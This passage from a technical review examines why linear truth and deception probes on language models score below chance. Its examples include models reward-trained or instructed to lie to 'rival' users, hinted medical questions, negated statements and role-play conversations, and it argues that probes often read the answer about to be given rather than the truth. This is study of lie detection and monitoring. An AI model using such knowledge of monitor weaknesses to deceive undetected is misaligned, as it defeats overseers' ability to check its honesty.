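A probe that scores 0.02 as a truth detector therefore scores 0.98 as a detector of the prescribed lie. Jayabahu computed both scores for 751 combinations of experiment and layer, and they always summed to 1 within rounding error. This agreement only checks the code, because the way the labels are defined means the scores must sum to 1.

### A score with two parts

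Suppose the probe's score mixes both properties, each coded as +1 or −1:

s = a·truth + b·action

On ally trials, action equals truth, so s = (a + b)·truth. On rival trials, action equals −truth, so s = (a − b)·truth. Training on ally trials reveals only a + b, but performance on rival trials depends on a − b. The table shows probes with the same a + b, assuming each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

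| a | b | AUROC on ally trials | AUROC on rival trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The probe inverts whenever b is greater than a. In the fourth row, the truth still shifts every score in the right direction, but the action shifts it further in the wrong one. In the third row, accuracy is exactly at chance though nothing has degraded, so Kumarappan and Mujoo's rule, which treats a fall to chance as degradation, would be wrong there.

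A simple model of the activations shows where a and b might come from. Suppose the activations contain truth along a direction v_T and action along a direction v_A, plus noise:

h = truth·v_T + action·v_A + noise

The simplest linear probe uses the difference between the average activations for the two labels. On ally trials, this difference points along v_T + v_A. Applied to rival trials, where h is truth·(v_T − v_A) plus noise, the probe gives an average score of

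(v_T + v_A)·(v_T − v_A)·truth = (‖v_T‖² − ‖v_A‖²)·truth

The probe's output inverts when the model represents the prescribed answer more strongly than the truth. Logistic regression weights directions differently, so real probes may not follow this rule exactly.

Now suppose we train the probe on equal numbers of ally and rival trials, labelled by truth, which Jayabahu calls mixed fitting. Action is then +1 as often as −1 for each value of the bit, so it cancels out of the averages and the probe points along v_T. If v_T and v_A are at right angles, the probe ranks both kinds of trial correctly.

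### The same activations, read by two probes

The table gives the AUROC for truth on held-out rival trials at the final layer. Both probes in each row read the same activations.

| Model | Lies to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (average of 3 runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
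| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first five rows, one probe recovers the truth perfectly, but someone with only the other, ally-trained probe might conclude that the model had overwritten it.

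The mixed probe differs from a sign-flipped copy of the ally-trained probe. A sign flip would give a cosine of −1 between their directions, but in four reward-trained models the cosine at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59. The mixed probe also can't be combining the prescribed answer with the user's role. The truth matches the prescribed answer for allies and is its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and role can express this exclusive-or. The activations must therefore carry the truth in some additional form.

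The comparison changes both the mix of training trials and their number. Mixed probes were trained on 700 trials and ally-trained probes on about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal numbers. More ally trials alone wouldn't have separated the labels, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating them. The finding that the bit remains readable doesn't depend on that share.

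### The prescribed answer or the actual one

A model that plays the game perfectly always gives the prescribed answer, so its trials can't show whether an inverted probe follows the prescribed answer or the answer the model is about to give. The last two rows of the table provide some evidence. The models in those rows told allies the truth but gave every rival the same bit, which was true about half the time by chance. The prescribed answer to a rival was still the opposite of the truth, so a probe that followed it should have inverted, but neither model's probe did.

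This makes sense if b multiplies the answer the model will actually give. That answer was constant across rival trials, so only the truth part of the score varied. But these models never learned to lie selectively, and they may not have computed the prescribed answer, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Another exception supports the same conclusion. An instructed Mistral-7B lied to every rival, yet its ally-trained probe scored 0.970. The model told allies the truth only 53 percent of the time, so its answers barely predicted the truth in the training data, and the probe had to rely on something else.

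A probe that read only the instructed Gemma's final answers would score about 0.20, because 20 percent of them were true, but the actual score was 0.015. This gap could arise even if the probe read the answer about to be given. In a later run of this model, all the truthful answers came on trials where the bit was 1, so the model may lean toward answering 1. A probe that reads how strongly the model favors one answer over the other could then rank nearly every pair in reverse, even though the model's final choice is sometimes right.

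### Frozen and refitted probes on the same trials

The two probes mentioned earlier, which scored 0.986 and 0.080, show the same ambiguity without any reward training. They differ only in the system prompt used in their training trials. Both were scored on the same rival activations, so the whole gap in scores must come from the probes.

Refitted probes can score very differently on prompts that make the model lie about equally often. Under two of the prompts, the model lied to rivals on 80.3 and 80.5 percent of trials, but the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Across all 12 pairs of prompts with lying rates within 5 percentage points of each other, Jayabahu found that the refitted probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's AUROCs differed by a median of 0.025 in the 10 pairs where it could be scored on both prompts.

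Deception probes also score below chance in some tests. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.374 in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, for questions from a benchmark of lying under pressure. They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, using different pairs of honest and dishonest prompts. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7 percent for the choice of layer. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused this low score. But when training prompts affect scores this much, a change in a refitted probe's score is poor evidence of a change inside the model.

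### When the model has to work out the bit

The most important limit on these results is that the prompt states the secret bit. A probe that recovers the bit may be reading a copy of the prompt, which would be a much weaker finding than showing that the model still represents a fact it knows.

Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model has to infer the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts swap the quantities or replace "fewer" with "more", so the model needs both the quantities and the rule to infer the bit.

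In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, separate probes at layers 8 and 16 could perfectly read which quantity was larger and which rule applied. The mixed probe for the bit was still at chance at both layers and reached 1.000 only by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, a mixed probe could read it by layer 4. The delay is good evidence that the probe wasn't copying the answer from the prompt. A mixed probe trained on two of the four question templates also recovered the bit on the other two, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onward.

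Ally-trained probes scored below chance here too, but not as far below. The lowest scores were 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B. Gemma lied on only 55 percent of rival trials and gave allies the right answer 73 percent of the time, while Qwen lied on 64 percent and answered allies correctly 86 percent of the time. Three attempts at reward training failed to produce a model that lied only to rivals about an inferred bit. The most striking result, a near-zero score in a model that always lies to rivals, has therefore been found only for bits stated in the prompt.

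Mixed fitting can separate truth from the prescribed answer without separating it from everything else that happens to accompany it in one task. Jayabahu trained a mixed probe on stated bits and applied it unchanged to inferred bits in a reward-trained Gemma. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a new probe trained on the inferred bits reached 1.000.

### Reading the bit and changing the answer

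A probe can recover the bit even when the model doesn't use that information to answer. To see which directions affect the answer, Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the instructed Gemma's activations at layer 32, at strengths from strongly negative to strongly positive. The following results are for rival trials with a secret bit of 1.

| Direction added | Range of truthful answers |
|---|---|
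| From the ally-trained probe | 16–93% |
| From the mixed probe | 37–52% |

The mixed probe reads the truth better than the ally-trained probe but has much less influence on the answer. In the reward-trained Gemma, its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. This fits the idea that the ally-trained direction contains more information about the answer the model is about to give.

Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial, so this result isn't proof. The vector could simply push the model toward answering 1, which is truthful only when the bit is 1. When the bit was 0, the instructed Gemma almost never answered truthfully at any strength with either direction.

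Removing the mixed probe's direction from the reward-trained Gemma left its answers unchanged, but a newly trained probe could still recover the bit perfectly. Because the information was still present, the experiment doesn't show whether the model used it.

### Earlier evidence from models with two personas

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had already pointed out that training on truthful answers leaves it unclear what a probe has learned to detect. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. In one addition task, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

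Probes trained on Alice's prompts were applied to Bob's. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 means the probe tracks the correct answer, and 0 means it tracks Bob's. Probes from middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, and the best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output.

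The correct answer was still available in those later layers. Probes trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels had an AUROC of about 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 in Alice's prompts. Training on labelled examples from the untruthful context was enough to find the correct answer, as with Jayabahu's mixed probes.

Jayabahu's ally-trained probes changed similarly with depth. In one reward-trained Gemma, the probe was intact through the middle layers, but its accuracy fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 by layer 27. In a reward-trained Llama, the probe read the truth perfectly at layers 10 to 13 and was completely inverted at layers 18 to 21. During Llama's reward training, the final-layer probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals at least 90 percent of the time, then collapsed to near zero, while probes in the middle layers continued to recover the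 bit.

These depths are close to those in the medical experiment, where the hinted letter took the lead at layer 28 in Gemma and layer 17 in Llama. The tasks are very different, so the similarity could be a coincidence. But we would expect it if each model prepares its answer at the final position in these layers and a probe there increasingly reads that answer.

### What this means for the medical hints

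The model answered all of Joswin and colleagues' flipped and resisted questions correctly when given no hint. Suppose C is correct, the physician suggests B, and a probe reads only the letter the model is about to output.

| Questions | Letter about to be output | Accuracy of an output-reading probe | Observed accuracy, physician's hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint, model was right | C | 100% | Above 90% |
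| Model resisted the hint | C | 100% | Almost 100% |
| Model followed the hint | B | 0% | About 5% |

A probe that reads the answer the model is about to give must score near zero on the flipped questions, whatever has happened to the correct answer inside the model, because the researchers chose those questions for their wrong output. The resisted questions don't help distinguish such a probe from one that reads the truth, because the output letter is correct on all of them.

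Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment has the same problem, because Llama answered all of their questions correctly without the jury.

With four letters, the two-part score works like the added rival signal described earlier. Each letter gets *a* points if it is correct and *b* points if the model is about to output it, so when the model follows the hint, the correct answer C scores *a* and the hinted answer B scores *b*. If *b* is larger than *a*, the probe picks B even though the signal for C is intact.

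Probe accuracy fell only moderately under the chief resident's hint. This doesn't fit a probe that reads only the output, but it could fit one whose score combines a signal for the output with a signal for the correct letter. If the model only slightly preferred the hinted letter, the output signal would be weak, and the signal for the correct letter could still outweigh it. The moderate fall would then suggest that some of the correct answer survived. However, a noisy reading of two nearly tied letters would look similar.

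### Training on questions the model gets wrong

Training the probe on questions the model gets wrong without a hint, as well as those it gets right, should in principle separate the correct answer from the answer the model is about to give. The models in the medical experiment were right on roughly 60 percent of questions, so training data with all the questions would include many examples where the correct letter and the output letter differ. In practice, those examples may not be enough to separate the two.

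In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained two probes on the same activations at the end of the prompt, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The table compares the correct-answer probe with Llama-3.1-8B's own answers.

| Test | Llama's accuracy | Gain from using the probe instead | Probe agrees with Llama |
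|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics questions from MMLU | 54.7% | +0.2 points | 91.1% |
| Biomedical research questions (PubMedQA) | 75.7% | 0 points | 96.4% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 56.7% | +19.6 points | 62.1% |

On the science questions, Llama was wrong 45.3 percent of the time, but the probe's answer differed from Llama's on only 8.9 percent of questions. The probe must therefore have given the same wrong answer as Llama on at least four-fifths of the questions Llama got wrong, even though it was trained on correct labels. When a model can't reliably answer a question, the letter it is about to give may be the best clue to the correct answer, and the probe learns to use it. Medical exam questions probably resemble the first two tests more than the third.

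The probes separated much better on TruthfulQA. The angles between the two sets of directions also grew with depth, from 60–80 degrees in the middle layers to nearly 90 degrees in later ones. So late activations can hold the correct answer and the chosen answer at the same time. Even here, a probe trained on a benchmark's answers may learn regularities in the benchmark that the model itself hasn't learned.

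### Letters and the options they stand for

In multiple-choice questions, a probe is especially likely to read the output because of where researchers attach it. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, which was also used in the medical experiment, using easy science questions. They then randomly reassigned the option letters, kept the option texts in the same order, and tested the probes without retraining them.

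At the line break after the last option, middle-layer probes could identify the winning option's place in the list but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, late-layer probes identified the new correct letter almost perfectly but could no longer identify the option's place. The models seem to choose an option first and then convert it into a letter.

Because these questions were easy, the correct letter and the model's output were usually the same, so the experiment can't show which one the probe read. It does show that a late probe at the answer position reads a letter rather than the content of an option. Mallen and colleagues' advice to use earlier layers is also hard to follow at this position, where Wong and colleagues found the choice only weakly readable until late in the network. The end of the option list would be a better place to probe.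 Joswin and colleagues' prompts put the hint after the options, and these models process text from left to right, so the hint can't change activations there.

### The model's opinion of its own answer

A correctness probe can also track a model's own judgement of an answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions about mathematics and film actors several times each. For each question, Lu took one correct and one wrong answer, recorded the model's activations at the end of each answer, and separately asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu counted only confident judgements.

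Cases where the model misjudged an answer help distinguish the two possibilities. A probe for correctness should rank correct answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu built a probe from the average difference between correct and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements, and transferred it from mathematics to films and from films to mathematics. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with an AUROC for that reversed order of 0.567 to 0.874.

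Lu then tried to isolate correctness by comparing correct and wrong answers within each type of judgement. The resulting direction still scored below chance in all eight tests, between 0.167 and 0.441, although one confidence interval included 0.5. The corresponding direction for the model's judgement scored above chance every time, between 0.572 and 0.928. One possible reason is that the two directions overlap, so the correctness direction still picks up some of the judgement.

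No one had pressured these models or told them to lie. The scores fell below chance because Lu tested the probes on cases where the model's judgement and the truth conflicted. Lu notes that these cases were selected, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

The medical experiment already includes similar cases, the questions that the models got wrong without any hint. If a frozen probe picks the model's wrong letter on most of these questions, it is mainly reading the answer the model is about to give, and its 5 percent accuracy after the physician's hint is not evidence of overwriting. If it often picks the correct letter, its drop in accuracy on the flipped questions would be much harder to explain by a change of output alone.

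## Probes that invert when a correlated feature or the context changes

In a probe's training data, truth can correlate with many properties besides the answer the model is about to give, such as whether two names belong together, how probable the wording is, and whether a reply follows instructions. A probe that tracks one of these properties will score below chance if the test data reverse that property's correlation with truth, even though nobody has pressured the model to change its answer. A conversation can also invert a probe, but researchers dispute what has changed in that case.

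### The word "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two early methods for reading a model's beliefs and found that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". Probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", failed on the same statements with "not" added.

A probe would fail like this if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together.

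| Statement | True? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

The two properties always agree on affirmative statements and always disagree on negated ones, so the probe would have an AUROC of 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones.

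Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions in the activations. In their model, the activation for a statement is, apart from noise,

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G separates true from false whatever the wording. The polarity-dependent direction t_P separates them too, but the opposite way round when the statement contains "not". In the Paris example, τ·p is +1 exactly when the city and country belong together.

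This is the two-part score from the secret-bit game, with negation in place of the rival. Suppose a probe is built from the average difference between true and false affirmative statements. The gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is then proportional to ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖², so the probe inverts on negated statements when the polarity-dependent part, t_P, is larger than t_G.

Whether a probe inverts on negated statements depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But on negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high only in the middle layers.

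Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.10. At layer 12 both explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction was ahead. These shares roughly predict the probe's behaviour. If the two directions are at right angles and the shares reflect their squared lengths, the gap between true and false negated statements at layer 7 should be

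(0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) = −58%

of the gap for affirmative ones, which is easily enough for near-total inversion if the affirmative statements are almost perfectly separated. At layer 12 the gap should be about zero. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues argue that their pair of directions describes a transitional stage of processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

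Whether a probe works on negated statements also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of that model. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann found occurs in weaker models, and that simple probes are good enough wherever a consistent truth direction exists.

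However, they tested each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, close to the point where the two directions are equally strong, so a later layer might have worked for more topics. Part of the apparent difference between models may come from how much of its processing of the sentence each model had completed by the chosen layer.

An older study, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), found signs of both effects. Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for statements about cities and for the negations of those statements. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements in one set was opposite to the direction in the other. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and eventually aligned. For statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller, the directions were still opposed in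 the 13B model at a depth where they already agreed in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association" and that a more abstract property, perhaps truth, becomes prominent later.

### Probable text and obedient answers

True statements are often more probable as text than false ones, so a truth probe might be detecting probability instead. Negation can reverse this relation too. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark report a correlation between truth and log probability of 0.85 for the affirmative city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlations are 0.95 and −0.89.

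A probe trained only to detect probability can also score below chance. One such probe was trained on text unrelated to facts, in which half the passages ended with the most likely next token and half with the hundredth most likely. It classified the affirmative Spanish statements accurately but did worse than chance on some data sets where probability and truth were negatively correlated. Its below-chance scores don't reflect a change in the model, because the probe was never trained on truth.

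Probes trained on number comparisons in both directions ("larger than" and "smaller than") were more than 95 percent accurate on the affirmative Spanish statements in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. Marks and Tegmark take results like this as evidence that the models represent truth as well as plausibility. In a multiple-choice question, the most probable letter is the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that tracks probability instead of truth is also tracking the model's output.

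Following instructions also usually accompanies truth, since models are trained to answer honestly. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the two with a formatting rule. They told Llama 3.3 70B to give its answer in square brackets, asked for 7 + 6, and filled in the reply as either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. One further test made false answers more probable than true ones, and another gave the character the model was playing a false private belief.

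The table shows the AUROC for truth of four of their probes. The second was trained on much the same statements as the first, plus some extra material, most importantly questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, with the correct answer still labelled as true.

| Training data | False answers more probable | Character believes the false answer | Correct answers break the format |
|---|---|---|---|
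| True and false statements | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |

The first probe was trained only on labels for truth and falsehood, using both affirmative and negated statements, yet it usually ranked "[11]" above "(13)" as the answer to 7 + 6. Eight of the nine earlier probes in the comparison scored below 0.4 on the formatting test. The researchers supplied both answers, and nobody had persuaded the model that 7 + 6 is 11, so an overridden answer can't explain the inversion.

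Von Klinski and colleagues designed the repaired probe's training data with these tests in mind, so its perfect scores are less impressive than they look. They also found a sign that other confounders remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 when the model played characters who reject basic facts.

Scores below 0.5 can turn up whenever a probe is tested on new data. The forum post *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports on probes for deception in five models. Their average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from their own data sets. In 30 tests on other data sets, the average was 0.468, and 11 of the results were below 0.5. Since the other 19 were at least 0.5, those 11 must have averaged 0.413 or less, so some were more than slightly below chance.

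### Opposite day

The previous examples changed the test statements, but Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, kept the questions the same and changed what came before them. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. For each question, they filled in "Yes" and "No" in turn and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers on questions with no earlier conversation.

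They summarise the probe's performance with a margin score,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the total. Any shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so a negative margin means that the probe ranks the answers in reverse on balance. Because the margin is a sum, a few extreme questions could make it negative, but plots of the two kinds of answer also show the reversal in the longer conversations described below.

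A user then tells the model that today is opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. The first exchange greatly weakened the separation between factual and non-factual answers, and two example questions with false answers reversed it. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern for both properties, though the results were noisier.

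Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned to detect which answer the model treats as the right one to give, which is normally the factual one. Gemma's own accuracy on such questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent on opposite day, which fits this explanation. They don't conclude that Gemma's belief about sound in space changed.

False answers in the prompt don't always have this effect. Before each exam question, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B five worked examples, three of which had wrong answers. Their truth probes performed almost exactly as well as after five correct examples. The opposite-day prompt contained fewer false answers but stated a rule that made them appropriate, so the rule may matter more than the examples. This explanation is tentative because the models and probes also differed.

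### Instructions to deceive

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a more direct version of the same situation. They asked models whether statements were true or false, using system prompts that told the models to be truthful, told them to be deceptive, or did neither. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 97 percent of simple affirmative statements when told to be truthful and on 10 percent when told to deceive. On negated statements, its accuracy fell from 93 to 32 percent.

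Long and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict the "True" or "False" that the model had been instructed to give. Probe accuracy was high under all three prompts and peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They infer that the factual signal persists when the model is instructed to deceive, and that later layers only select the opposite word.

Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts it shows that the information about the truth is still there. But the researchers trained a new probe for each prompt, and a new probe succeeds whether the original direction has stayed the same or reversed, so the experiment doesn't show which happened.

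They argue that the signal must be preserved because a single dividing plane predicts the instructed label under all three prompts. If one plane did so, it would point to the opposite conclusion, because the side that held true statements under the truthful prompt would hold false ones under the deceptive prompt, which is inversion. Applying the probe from the truthful prompt unchanged to the deceptive one, and scoring it against the truth, would show whether the signal is preserved or inverted at each layer.

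Long and colleagues also broke the activations into sparse features and found that deceptive instructions changed the average feature values much more than switching between truthful and neutral prompts did. In Llama, the change was sharpest around layers 10 to 15. However, they averaged over true and false statements, so the change could be a shift that is the same for both. Such a shift would leave a probe's ranking of the statements intact, so the result doesn't show that the representation of truth flipped.

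### Conversations that reverse only some answers

Lampinen and colleagues wanted a probe that doesn't depend on which answer the model is supposed to give, so they trained a new one on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling the factual answer as factual in both cases. They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a language model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

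After these conversations, the new probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly, but it reversed the ranking on questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way.

| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either conversation |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
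| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The researchers included the chakras partly because the correct answers to questions about consciousness, such as "Do you experience qualia?", are debatable. The reversal appeared as soon as the probe could read factual answers reliably, around layers 24 to 26, and persisted through the later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Results were similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation.

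The opposite-day examples prevented the probe from learning which answer the model was expected to give. But the speaker's beliefs still matched the truth in these examples, so the probe could have learned to detect those beliefs instead.

| Situation | Expected answer | What the speaker seems to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | True | True |
| Opposite day | False | True |
| Conversation about chakras | False | False |

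Someone playing opposite day knows the real answer and says the reverse, but the speaker in the chakras conversation appears to believe what they say. A probe trained on the first two rows could learn to track the speaker's belief, and it would then invert on the third. This is another case of aliasing, because the additional training data didn't separate the speaker's belief from truth.

In their character test, von Klinski and colleagues included a prompt in which Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 and the reply may agree or disagree with her. Eight of the nine earlier probes still scored above chance, between 0.621 and 1.000. Stating a belief in a sentence is therefore usually not enough to invert a probe, but a long conversation in which the model itself has repeatedly stated the belief might be enough.

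### Has the model's verdict changed?

The simplest interpretation of these reversals is that the model now treats the false claim as true. Such a change needn't be a malfunction. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested truth probes on statements that followed a related premise, such as "The children are wet" after "Four children are playing in some water". The probes' outputs responded to the premise, as they should if they reflect how likely a statement is given the preceding text. Moving the premise's activation along the probe's direction also changed the later statement's position along that direction, so the models appear to use it to draw the inference. But premises that should have made no difference often changed the outputs too.

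If a conversation has changed the model's verdict on a claim, the model should also defend the new answer against objections, draw conclusions from it, and keep it when the role ends. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports two of these tests on Llama 3.3 70B. It compares ordinary fine-tuning on a historical figure's answers with a deeper form of character training, and with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model broadly harmful. It measures the probe's shift on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

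| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern false claims that the historical figure would have believed, while the last shift is for false claims about historical atrocities, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the probe's output shifted least where the model was least committed to the claim. System prompts alone made the model identify as the character every time, but Sturgeon and colleagues found little change in its representation of truth.

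This result is hard to reconcile with the reversals in Gemma. The position of the statement doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results whether they placed it in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The models differ, and a description of a character may have less effect than a transcript in which the model has already committed itself. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test whether Gemma would defend its new answers or reason from them.

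The same tests would suit the physician's hints. A physician's hint is some evidence, so a model might revise its diagnosis in response. If it has, its answer to a follow-up question about treatment should fit the hinted diagnosis, whereas if it has merely repeated the hinted letter, the treatment should more often fit the original diagnosis.

### Is it playing a part?

Lampinen and colleagues instead favour the interpretation that the activations represent what the model's current role would say. If so, the probe's output should change with the speaker, even within one conversation. They tested this with a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model take opposite sides on whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's margin swung back and forth as the model switched roles. A lasting change of answer would not produce that pattern.

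The model's role also seems to matter more than the subject. When the model wrote a science-fiction story at a user's request about a civilisation inside the Sun, the probe's output hardly changed on questions about the story. A story about a language model becoming conscious had somewhat more effect, but much less than the conversations did. In another test, the researchers added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved a good part of the way back but did not rise above chance. The rapid shift fits a change of role, but the incomplete recovery means that something more persistent may also be involved.

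A stronger test of this interpretation is to look for the model's default answer while the role is still active. If the model is only playing a part, some probe should be able to find that answer. Von Klinski and colleagues ran this test with 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, an astrologer and a medieval physician. They took the false answer each character gave and the true answer the model gave as an ordinary assistant, and placed both after the character's system prompt, so that a probe couldn't separate true answers from false ones by recognising the prompt.

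In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from an AUROC of 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers shared a prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The probe whose training included orders to answer wrongly hardly changed, from 0.980 to 0.976, so the activations still separated true answers from false ones almost perfectly. A reader with only the "Did you lie?" probe might wrongly conclude that the characters' beliefs had replaced the model's own.

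### Or does the direction mean something else?

A third possibility is that the model's verdict is intact but the probe's direction no longer represents it. The two probes just compared support this for single prompts, since probes trained differently rank the same answers in the same contexts in opposite orders. In that setting, the true answer was also less probable and less consistent with the prompt than the false one, so the failing probes could have been tracking either property.

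Small changes of wording can alter the direction a probe learns, even without role-play. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes at the final token. For simple facts, the new directions were almost at right angles to those learned from bare statements. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions stayed closely aligned with the originals. Much of the change therefore came from reading activations where the model is about to produce an answer, and there is no reason to think that its classification of the statement as true or false had changed.

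Lampinen and colleagues also tested a direction that predicts, just before the answer, whether the answer should be "Yes". Adding this direction to the activations made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but less likely after the chakras conversation. This is good evidence that a direction's role can reverse with context, but the main experiment used a different direction, and this one's effect on the consciousness questions didn't reverse.

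The probe's results on the general science questions did not reverse after the chakras conversation, which is evidence against its direction having changed meaning across all topics. Any change of meaning must be limited to the topic of the conversation. This would be the case if the direction stood for the speaker's belief, since someone who believes in chakras can still be right about sound in space.

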